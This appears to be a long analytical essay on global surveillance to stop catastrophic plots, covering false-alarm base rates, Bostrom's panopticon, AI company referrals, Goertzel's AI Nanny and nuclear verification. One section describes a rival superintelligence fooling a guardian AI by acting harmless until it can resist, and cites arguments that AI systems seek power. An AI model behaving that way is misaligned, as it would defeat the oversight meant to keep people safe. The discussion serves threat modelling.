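A guardian can always catch more plotters by treating more people as suspects. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people, which would be very accurate for a system that predicts human behavior. In a world of 8 billion, it flags 8 million innocent people. Even if it also catches all 8,000 plotters, 999 out of every 1,000 people it flags are innocent. This proportion is so high because the base rate, the share of the population that is plotting, is only one in a million in this example.

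Those 8 million false alarms come from checking everybody once. If the guardian checked everybody daily, with the same error rate and independent errors each day, it would flag about 30 percent of innocent people within a year.

A typical system for detecting plotters gives each person a score and flags those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more plotters. If the scores of plotters and of innocent people form two bell curves of equal width, the averages of the two groups would have to be about eight standard deviations apart for the system to miss only one plotter in 80,000 while flagging only one innocent person in 10,000. By comparison, the average heights of men and women are about two standard deviations apart.

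Published estimates of the number of false alarms per real terrorist or plot vary widely. The Wall Street Journal reported a doctoral student's calculation that even a very accurate algorithm could produce about 10,000 for every real hit. The title of Munk's (2017) literature review, *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, gives a figure ten times higher. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security expert Bruce Schneier arrives at a billion false alarms per real plot. He counts events such as emails, calls and purchases instead of people, and assumes a trillion events a year, ten real plots, and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Police would then have 27 million potential plots to investigate every day. The estimates differ largely because the writers count different things and make different assumptions about how rare plots are.

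### Searching data for terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies became interested in data mining, or searching large databases for patterns that predict behavior. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that it is the wrong tool for finding terrorists. A search with 99 percent accuracy would wrongly flag about 3 million of 300 million Americans. If the search were for the 19 hijackers, it would flag about 158,000 innocent people for each hijacker.

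They don't expect better algorithms to solve this, because there are too few attacks to learn from and each is planned differently. Credit card companies, by contrast, can study many thousands of known frauds a year. Retailers have data on millions of customers, but more than 90 percent of the people they pick out for advertising don't buy anything. Retailers can accept that error rate because each mistake costs them about a dollar in postage.

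Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, tried to find the hijackers this way in the days after the attacks. He searched for people with traits that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. The search first produced 32,000 names, which he eventually narrowed to the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous. Jonas and Harper point out that the attackers and their methods were already known by then. Even with this advantage, his list included only five of the 19 hijackers, which corresponds to an interception rate of 26 percent.

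Jonas and Harper would rather have investigators start with known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, were suspects before the attacks. They used their real names in the United States, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, a problem that more data about everybody else would not have fixed.

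Following a known terrorist's connections largely avoids the base-rate problem, because a terrorist's close associates are much more likely to be terrorists than people chosen at random. It works less well against someone who acts alone and has no suspicious associates, and such people would be far more dangerous than they are now if a weapon of mass destruction were easy to make.

The National Research Council is more open to data mining, though it concludes that identifying terrorists automatically is neither feasible nor desirable. It thinks software can help people decide where to send scarce investigators. Searching for patterns that preceded earlier attacks might also uncover similar plots and push terrorists toward methods they haven't tried. The council considers capability much easier to judge than intent, since purchases and training leave evidence. It found no scientific support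 for inferring terrorist intent from behavior or physiological signs. A guardian would therefore do better to look for preparations than for dangerous personalities.

Chatham House (2019), in a paper on AI and counterterrorism, argues that where predictive methods accurately direct attention to likely threats, fewer citizens need more invasive monitoring. Today's AI can read a message in context, which the systems of 2006 and 2008 could not, and this may greatly reduce false alarms. But real threats would still be rare, so the error rate would have to be extremely low for most alarms to be real.

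### Detention or a visit

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the person flagged. Bostrom suggests that in an emergency, governments without universal monitoring might jail anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. If easily made nuclear weapons had already ruined a few great cities, he expects the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He offers this as a political prediction and does not recommend the policy.

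With 8,000 plotters, this policy would imprison 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for each plotter. That is a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, or one innocent person in 10,000, which is a tenth of the rate in the earlier example. Asher's list contained 239 innocent people for each hijacker, so it would have failed this standard even with the benefit of hindsight.

Expected deaths cannot be a government's only test for detaining someone, because that test could justify jailing anybody. A 1 percent chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which seems to outweigh one person's freedom. But suppose that anyone could make a disease that kills 4 billion people. A person picked at random, with a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to use it, would represent 4,000 expected deaths, and the same argument would justify jailing them too. A government would therefore also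 need a principle about what it may do to people who have done nothing wrong.

Governments have detained innocent people on a large scale before. The National Research Council notes that the United States interned citizens of Japanese origin after the attack on Pearl Harbor, apologized in 1988, and later paid reparations. Detention could also add to the danger. If one in a thousand (an invented figure) of the 800,000 innocent prisoners came out wanting to destroy civilization, the apocalyptic residual would grow by a tenth.

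However, an alarm doesn't have to lead to prison. In Bostrom's imagined system of universal monitoring, an officer first contacts the person to ask for an explanation or a better view, and may then send an inspector. Only the few who ignore repeated warnings are arrested. Bostrom also mentions milder alternatives to jailing people on weak evidence, such as barring them from the necessary equipment, or making only those on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear monitoring devices.

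This is a good reply to much of the objection from false alarms. If each visit took two officers one day, 8 million visits a year would occupy about 73,000 officers, which the world's police forces could manage. The reply fails if the system produces 8 million false alarms every day, because the visits would then need 16 million officers on duty at once. It also assumes there is time for a visit and that the inspector can tell a plotter from an innocent person.

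AI companies already use a graded response of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag ChatGPT conversations and trained staff review them in context. Staff investigate the more serious cases further, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many of these referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations they came from. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate the false-alarm rate or the interception rate.

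One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. Even in a graded system, an alarm can lead to weeks in jail before anyone has established what the person intended.

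The opposite error happened in Canada, where OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 but did not alert the police. The account's alleged owner is now accused of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes an apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not alerting the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to contact the police, which OpenAI denies.

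In both the Tumbler Ridge and al-Mihdhar cases, somebody had noticed the danger, and the failure came afterwards. An interception rate therefore has to include the steps that follow detection. If detection, referral and the police response each worked 99.9 percent of the time, about 24 of 8,000 attempts would still succeed.

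## What total monitoring would consist of, and what a superintelligent watcher changes

Bostrom's paper contains the best-known design for near-total monitoring, the "high-tech panopticon", which covers every step from a suspicious act to an arrest. It is named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.

### From the tag to the arrest

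Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a recording device around the neck, which he calls a "freedom tag". He describes it as slightly more advanced than things people already wear or carry, such as ankle tags for offenders, police body cameras and mobile phones. The tag would continuously upload encrypted video and audio. AI software would interpret the recordings in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing.

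If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" reviews the video and audio and decides what to do. The officer can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

People would be allowed to take the tag off only where other sensors could do the same job. Bostrom says these places would include most indoor spaces and motor vehicles, so the system would also need cameras and microphones in most homes, workplaces and cars. This monitoring would largely defeat encryption, because the authorities could watch what people type and what appears on their screens.

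To protect privacy, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can remove faces and name tags until they're needed for an investigation. Software and human overseers monitor the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom doesn't say whom the overseers answer to.

He stresses that the details are illustrative. Glasses could replace the necklace, and ordinary citizens could do some of the officers' work. For instance, a random group of 100 people could watch an anonymized clip and vote on whether to investigate it. If at least 10 percent said yes, the authorities would receive the original. Outcomes would depend heavily on the public mood. If each viewer has a 5 percent chance of voting to investigate an innocent person, and the viewers vote independently, about 3 percent of innocent people's clips reach the authorities. If a frightening news story raises that chance to 10 percent, about 55 percent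 do.

### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. He thinks the system would become affordable at that price, but he doesn't break the figure down or claim that the system would cost so little today.

At that price, monitoring today's population of about 8.3 billion would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. That is just under 1 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $120 trillion) and a little over half a percent at purchasing power parity (roughly $215 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. In 2019, when the paper came out, the same calculation gave about 1.2 percent at market rates and 0.8 percent at purchasing power parity, so Bostrom's claim was true only on the second measure.

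Market exchange rates are better for estimating the cost of cameras, chips and data centers, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity is better for estimating the officers' wages. On either measure, the world average understates the burden on poor countries. In a country with an average income of $1,000, the system would take 14 percent of GDP. Rich countries would have to pay for the system in poor ones or accept large gaps in coverage.

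A budget of $140 per person per year comes to 1.6 cents an hour, which has to pay for the device, network, storage, analysis and staff. Even video at a modest one megabit per second adds up to about four terabytes per person per year. Words are much cheaper to handle. If a person says and writes 20,000 words a day, and AI software can read a million words for 20 cents, reading everything that person says and writes would cost about $1.50 a year, not counting recording and transcribing speech. A government on a tight budget would therefore probably start with messages and conversations, and analyze video only when something in them seemed suspicious.

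AI can already do much of the reading that surveillance requires. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a 2024 interview with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom noted that governments have been able to record everybody's phone calls for a couple of decades, but needed a human analyst to go through what any one person had said. He thought that the AI of 2024, or of the very near future, could analyze what everybody says and writes and infer their opinions of the government fairly accurately. He cited no test of this, but OpenAI's automated scanning of ChatGPT conversations shows that a company can already screen messages on a very large scale.

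Bostrom's cost estimate covers running the system once everyone has agreed to it. It leaves out what it would take to get reluctant countries to join, which might mean a war. It also leaves out what people would lose. Bostrom says they might become "more guarded and blandly conventional" if they believed everything they did was on the record. One successful break-in could also expose the private lives of millions of people.

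The sum also leaves out savings. Bostrom thinks the system could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons, perhaps by more than the system would cost. He adds that people might trust each other more and cooperate in ways they now avoid. These benefits depend on the system working as intended.

### Does Bostrom recommend it?

Journalists and critics have often treated the panopticon as a proposal. After Bostrom described it at a TED conference, Futurism reported that he was proposing it, though it also quoted his warning that mass surveillance carries "massive risks". Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* calls it "Bostrom's plan" but acknowledges that Bostrom does not claim it would be desirable all things considered.

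The paper gives some support to both readings. Bostrom chose the sinister name "freedom tag" to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a device. He also says that anyone trying to protect civilization might sensibly begin with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials and equipment. But he published the paper in a policy journal and opened it with a summary of policy implications, where he writes that civilization "would need" real-time worldwide surveillance for a general defense against inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. He closes by telling readers who can influence policing on a large scale that fundamental changes may be the only way to general protection.

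In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Bostrom said he found it odd that people accused him of advocating a device he had deliberately given an Orwellian name. He said his gut sympathies were with the punks who defy the state bureaucracy, but that he probably didn't know what would make the future go best and was closer to agnostic. Asked for a benign version, he suggested a small village or a kibbutz, where people know a lot about one another and a cheat cannot simply move on to the next victim. But villagers can all watch each other, whereas the people who wear the tags cannot watch the officers.

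Whether or not he wants such a system, critics can dispute his claim that only it would give general protection if destruction became easy enough. They can also fairly object that a vivid design with a cost estimate may persuade readers who skip the caveats.

### What superintelligence would add

The panopticon's software only has to classify what people are doing, and human officers make the decisions, so it does not need a superintelligence. In Goertzel's AI Nanny, one system both classifies and decides. Goertzel imagines it as perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. Besides its surveillance feeds and robots, it would be connected to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars.

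A superintelligent watcher's main advantages over ordinary AI would have to come from better judgment, because ordinary AI already removes nearly all the labor of monitoring. If each human watcher could follow ten live feeds, and watchers worked in three shifts, monitoring everybody would take about 2.5 billion watchers. If software instead referred one person in a thousand to an officer each day, and each referral took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour days could handle them all. A superintelligence could replace those officers too, but this would save little money compared with a total bill of more than a trillion dollars.

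A superintelligent watcher could draw conclusions from less data. Suppose that one laboratory in a million is secretly making a weapon, and that a certain clue, such as an odd pattern of purchases, is ten times as common at these laboratories as at innocent ones. Finding that clue makes a laboratory about ten times as likely to be guilty. With two independent clues of this strength, the odds of guilt are still only one in 10,000, but with six they are even. A human analyst might notice two of the clues, while a superintelligence might find all six in existing records. It might then need inspectors at a few sites instead of cameras everywhere.

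A superintelligent guardian might work out what it needs to know from limited data, which weakens the argument that it must watch almost everything. But if a secret project and a legal one leave identical traces in the data, even a superintelligence can't use that data to tell them apart. Clues are also rarely independent, and six versions of the same clue are worth little more than one. A guardian with fewer sensors would also depend more on each of them, so a single false record could do more damage.

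Fewer sensors would not necessarily mean more privacy. A watcher that can infer a hidden laboratory from electricity bills and purchases can probably infer an illness or an affair from the same records. People would see few cameras and might greatly underestimate how much the watcher knew.

A superintelligence could also watch without any human seeing the footage. This would protect people from officers who gossip, blackmail or spy on former lovers. If it reported only preparations for mass murder, most people might come to mind it no more than they mind a spam filter reading their email. But they would have to trust that it reported nothing else. They would also lose a safeguard against tyranny, because the surveillance would no longer depend on people who could refuse to help a tyrant.

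Goertzel tries to build in some of this trust. His Nanny would be strongly inhibited from taking actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. The limit is sensible, but the Nanny would have to apply it to itself, and when it acted in secret, nobody could check whether it had guessed the majority's view correctly.

### Access, force and rivals

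A guardian, however intelligent, cannot analyze a room it receives no information from, so somebody must install sensors or let inspectors in. Somebody or something must also stop the project once the guardian has found it, which is why Bostrom's system has police units and Goertzel's has robots. A guardian that could only give advice would depend on officials who might ignore it or arrive too late.

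A rival superintelligence would be harder to guard against than a human plotter. Goertzel compares the Nanny to a person supervising a room full of chimps, but this fits only while humans are building the rival. Once the rival is running, it can work out what the Nanny expects to see. If its ability is similar to the Nanny's, it might show the Nanny exactly that, or behave like a harmless program until it was strong enough to resist.

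Goertzel's design makes this problem worse. To keep the Nanny safe, he gives it a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. A rival without that inhibition could start out weaker and overtake it. The Nanny would therefore have to find nearly all rivals while they are still weaker.

If the surveillance missed a rival, the Nanny itself might also become more dangerous. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel trusts the Nanny partly because he thinks that this applies to systems competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no such competitors unless someone managed "to sneak past its defenses".

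It is also unclear whether anyone could build a safe guardian. According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon have suggested that this would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a superintelligence with reliably good goals. Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be much easier to build, because it would not have to keep its goals intact while radically improving itself. That difference is real, but a system that controls the world's robots and judges which technologies to forbid would need very good goals even if it never became smarter. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, the guardian cannot provide time to solve these problems, because its builders would have to solve most of them first.

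### States that refuse and officials who are exempt

Total monitoring works only in the countries that install it. If 5 percent of would-be destroyers lived in countries that refused to join, even perfect monitoring everywhere else would miss them, and others could move there. Border guards would help against smuggled equipment, but would do little against a disease already released in one of those countries.

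Bostrom says an effective global institution could compel every state to take part, or a sufficiently dominant superpower could impose a system on everyone else in an emergency. Goertzel accepts that his Nanny would require something like a world government. It would need either unusually close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party to install it without asking the others. He expects cooperation to become easier once leaders understand the danger.

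The Cold War is a reason to doubt that states would agree to total monitoring. Bostrom points out that both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Permanent foreign access to every home and office would be a much larger concession than giving up some missiles. Coercing a nuclear-armed state that refused would also be very dangerous.

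States that joined would probably still want exemptions. Recordings from a weapons laboratory or a cabinet meeting would be extremely valuable to any spy who got into the system, so governments would have a good reason to leave them out. But exempt officials and scientists would often be the people with the best access to dangerous materials and large computers. Exemptions matter especially for AI, because a government's own project may be among the most likely sources of a rival superintelligence. If that project were exempt, the system could fail to detect a rival superintelligence even while watching every citizen.

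Removing the exemptions would create a different problem, because the officers would see how weapons are made. Bostrom's estimate of the apocalyptic residual implies that a staff of a million would include at least one person willing to destroy civilization. Careful hiring could lower that number, and redaction would limit what each officer learned, but someone would still have to examine the parts of the recording that showed the danger.

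### Dangers that the software does not recognize

Besides raising false alarms, the system would miss some real plots, and it would be most likely to miss those that used a new method. Software can flag the assembly of a known weapon because somebody has described what that looks like. If a student discovers that three household objects make a bomb, the student's behavior won't match any forbidden pattern until others know about the discovery.

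Bostrom answers that a system already in place could switch to watching for the new danger within hours or days. This would help against people who copy the discovery, but it wouldn't stop the discoverer. If the discovery is a disease that kills billions, one person is enough to release it.

A superintelligence might do better by working out for itself which combinations of objects are dangerous. But it would have to discover black balls before anyone else did, and keep a list of them. That list would be very dangerous, because anyone who gained control of the guardian would have it.

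The panopticon is designed to watch people. Its tags are cameras worn around the neck, and Bostrom's point about encryption assumes that somebody is sitting at a screen. If AI systems do the research in a data center, the tags may have nothing to record. A guardian worried about rival superintelligences would therefore need to watch machines as well.

### Would the watchers do the job?

Tabarrok goes further and doubts that a world surveillance state would even try to do its job properly. His *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that having the power to solve a problem doesn't give a government a reason to solve it. Governments could already tax carbon and stop subsidizing fossil fuels, but most don't, because organized groups benefit from present policy and the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. He expects a world state to be worse, since it could spread the burden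 over billions more people.

He also thinks such a state would create new dangers. To stay in power it would want weapons that nobody else had, so it would search the urn for black balls while suppressing inventions that might threaten its position, including some that would protect people. It would also have to deal with the many people who resented it, and if it resorted to mass killing, the deaths could reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population. Finally, he considers it a massive risk in itself to have an AI that receives most of what humanity sees and hears and can call out armed officers.

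The comparison with subsidies is weaker for diseases than for AI. Hardly anyone profits from letting a mass murderer release a pathogen, and rulers have strong reasons to prevent it because they could die too. Many powerful people would profit from a more capable AI, or at least expect to. They would lobby for exceptions, and officials might want the technology for themselves. A world surveillance state might therefore be fairly diligent about stopping people who try to make plagues, but do a bad job of policing AI developers.

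It is less clear that the state would seek black balls. Much of the demand for terrible weapons comes from rivalry between states, which a world government would reduce, but some would remain. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons to deter anyone from rebuilding their own, and Tabarrok notes that some of the deadliest wars in history were fought within a single country.

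His worry about the AI applies to some designs more than others. Bostrom's software passes suspicious feeds to human officers, who can decline to act on them. Goertzel's Nanny decides for itself and has its own robots. A watcher with more intelligence and more power to act is more likely to catch a rival in time, but it would also do more harm if its goals were wrong.

Bostrom concedes in a note that his remedies could make civilization more vulnerable, for instance if leaders with powerful surveillance became more prone to foolish decisions about risky technologies. Neither he nor Tabarrok estimates how likely this is. Tabarrok's examples show that governments often misuse power or neglect problems they could solve, but not that a world surveillance state would cause more catastrophes than it prevented. That also depends on how easy destruction becomes. If anyone could make a disease that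 killed billions, even a corrupt and incompetent system might save more lives than it took. The same system would prevent very little, and still bring its own dangers, if such a technology never appeared.

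## Detectable footprints and the record of nuclear monitoring

Premise 4 is that a guardian that watched more narrowly would miss some attempts. How many it would miss depends on a project's footprint, meaning the observable traces it leaves, such as materials, buildings, energy use, purchases, staff and emissions. Four properties of a footprint matter to anyone looking for it:

1. Its size. A factory is easier to notice than a spare room.
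2. Its distinctiveness, or how easily an observer can tell it from the footprint of lawful work.
3. Its timing. A trace that appears years before the weapon is ready leaves time to act.
4. Whether the project has to pass through a chokepoint, a scarce input with so few suppliers that watching them reveals most of the users.

A footprint can have some of these properties and lack others. A nuclear test, for example, leaves an enormous footprint that is hard to mistake for anything lawful, but it happens only after the bomb has been built.

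Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case and are unusually easy to monitor. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that the hardest step in making a bomb is getting the nuclear material, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The material is therefore a chokepoint. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, which makes them easier to track than most substances. Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) adds that producing bomb material requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while final assembly can happen in a small laboratory. Monitors have concentrated on production, which also comes early in the process.

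Nuclear weapons programs can be hard to distinguish from civilian nuclear power because both use much of the same equipment. States dealt with this by requiring each other to declare their civilian plants. A government has little peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, so an undeclared one is suspicious.

### How the monitoring works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

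The IAEA's basic method is bookkeeping. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the books by counting, weighing and measuring radiation. They can't measure every container precisely, so they check many quickly and a random sample carefully. If somebody has taken a little material from 50 of 1,000 containers, carefully checking 45 at random gives inspectors about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of the 50, and checking 90 raises the chance to about 99 percent. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance for the most sensitive material. But accounting misses a plant that the state never declared, because the books cover only what the state reports.

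IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The agency chose these intervals so that it would notice a diversion before anyone could finish a bomb. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anybody has touched the material. Critics consider the intervals out of date because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster than the equipment the IAEA assumed when it set them.

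In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of nuclear material that the state can't explain. Sampling can expose work that ended years ago, so it is better at catching lies than at giving early warning. The inspectors have to know which building to visit, and the state has to let them in.

Satellites can observe construction work and detect a reactor's heat with infrared sensors, all without anyone's permission. But they can't see what people are doing under a roof, and other governments usually won't believe a suspicious image until someone visits the site.

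The test-ban network has about 300 stations. Some detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. Analysts locate a blast much as seismologists locate an earthquake, or run a model of the winds backward to find where particles came from. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. It can't detect a bomb that nobody tests, and the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without having tested the design.

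### What the monitors caught and missed

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while bound by the treaty not to: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None had a bomb while still a member. No state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under full safeguards. Most of the serious violators instead built secret plants, which the early agreements were not designed to find.

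Iraq ran its secret nuclear weapons program in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting. It came close to making a bomb, and outsiders discovered the program only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

The inspectors did better with North Korea. Their first inspections, in the early 1990s, showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Diplomats obtained a freeze in 1994, but it collapsed in 2002. North Korea then left the treaty and tested its first bomb in 2006. The inspectors had caught the violation more than a decade before the test, but other governments failed to stop the weapons program.

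Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that it had "very likely" been a secret reactor. Syria's purchases of large amounts of the mineral barite counted against it. The government said the barite was for hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents gave a different purpose, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

Libya bought centrifuge technology from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan without the IAEA noticing. Libya gave up the program in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Iran also built enrichment and heavy-water plants without declaring them, and they became public knowledge in 2002.

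Every program that the early safeguards missed was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. That was partly luck, since it took a war to expose Iraq's program and an air raid to destroy Syria's reactor.

After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets the IAEA ask to take samples almost anywhere in a country. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have adopted it. Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards that include the Protocol, but they have hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon under them. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites there, but one success in one known attempt is very little evidence of how often these safeguards would catch a weapons program.

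The strongest monitoring systems for other nuclear treaties have similar records. Across the three American-Russian treaties with extensive inspections, Baker finds one allegation of serious secret cheating, which concerned a banned Russian missile that the United States itself detected. No state has clearly violated a test ban, though evidence about a possible test in 1979 is mixed.

A well-kept secret would not appear in these records. Baker gives two reasons to think few such secrets exist. Governments want nuclear weapons partly to deter enemies and impress people, which works only if others know about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Israel and South Africa, however, were slow to announce theirs. The IAEA is also cautious about concluding that a country has no undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating this for 60 of the 132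 states that had both kinds of agreement.

The agency depends heavily on national intelligence services, whose tips Baker considers irreplaceable for finding secret plants. The diplomats who designed the early safeguards assumed that these services would find such plants and report them, but this did not happen in Iraq.

### Smaller plants

Gas centrifuges have made secret enrichment plants harder to find. Enriching uranium means separating two isotopes that are chemically almost identical. The early American plants did this by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which required some of the largest buildings in the world and as much electricity as a big city. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the slightly heavier molecules drift toward the wall. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many together, but it still uses only about one-fiftieth as much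 electricity as the early plants for the same amount of enrichment.

A centrifuge plant can fit into an ordinary industrial building or a tunnel and doesn't need a conspicuous power supply, so its footprint is smaller and less distinctive. It also gives less warning, because a state can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make bomb material. There is still a chokepoint, though a weaker one, because centrifuges need specialized parts that few companies make. This is one reason why intelligence services monitor nuclear-related trade. Khan's network showed that a determined supplier can evade export controls for years.

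### Three inspections or seven

No monitoring system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union argued over this in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have given more assurance, but also more opportunities for spying.

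Suppose that 70 suspicious tremors occurred each year (an invented figure) and that inspectors chose among them at random. If a state carried out one secret test a year for ten years, seven inspections a year would have about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one test, and three would have about a 35 percent chance. Seismology can help with such estimates, but not with deciding whether 65 percent is enough or whether the extra assurance is worth the extra spying. Daley says that no technical expert had produced the figures of seven and three, and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

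Choosing an interception rate for a guardian would be a political judgment of the same kind.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows how quickly monitors can lose track of material they had been measuring for years. Before June 2025, the IAEA knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

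On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that day, which the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Later that month, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

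The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. Another war began in February 2026. That June, Grossi said an interim deal between the United States and Iran would give inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to grant it (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against it.

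Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the following quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It also can't rule out that Iran has diverted its declared material.

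Each side blames the other for the inspectors' absence. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador, who called safe access "materially impossible" because of the strikes, and Iran's president, who offered inspections as part of a wider agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning.

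Watching more people probably would not have solved this. The IAEA knew what it was looking for and how much of it there was, but lost track of it because Iran refused to let inspectors in. Cameras in every Iranian home would have needed the same government's permission. Force has not been a good substitute for consent either, since the strikes damaged the plants but also led Iran to end the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) concludes from the longer history that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although technology has also limited it.

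### Whether AI helps the builders or the watchers

Allison and Herzog model how AI might change the balance between hiding a nuclear program and detecting one. AI could supply expertise that a state lacks and, combined with 3D printing, help it make parts at home instead of buying them abroad, where trade controls might expose the purchase. AI can also search satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret program, and it already helps the test-ban organization distinguish explosions from earthquakes. They expect the tools available to weapons builders to improve steadily, because companies profit from better general-purpose AI. Detection, by contrast, has tended to improve in jumps after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's program.

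The model scores concealment and detection. Concealment starts at 20 and can rise to 120. Detection starts at 50 and rises in steps, to 59 over ten years in the ordinary case or to 82 with a "moonshot" of three large, early improvements. The chance of detecting a secret program falls as concealment's lead over detection grows, but never below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year, as if ten capable states each had a 0.5 percent annual chance of trying. In one version, attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead, because states see an opportunity.

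The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected program within ten years.

| Initial doubling time of concealment | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk if concealment improves slowly, but helps much less if concealment improves very fast. In that case, Allison and Herzog think governments would gain more by controlling the AI models and the supply of parts, or by giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

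The model is meant to organize the problem, not to forecast, and its results depend heavily on scores chosen by judgment. Under its formula, detection of a program that began today is almost certain, which is hard to reconcile with the monitoring record in Iraq or Syria. By the eighth year of the slowest scenario, the chance of detection is only about 14 percent. Real monitoring has probably never been as good as the first result implies, and there is little reason to expect it to become as poor as the second implies so soon.

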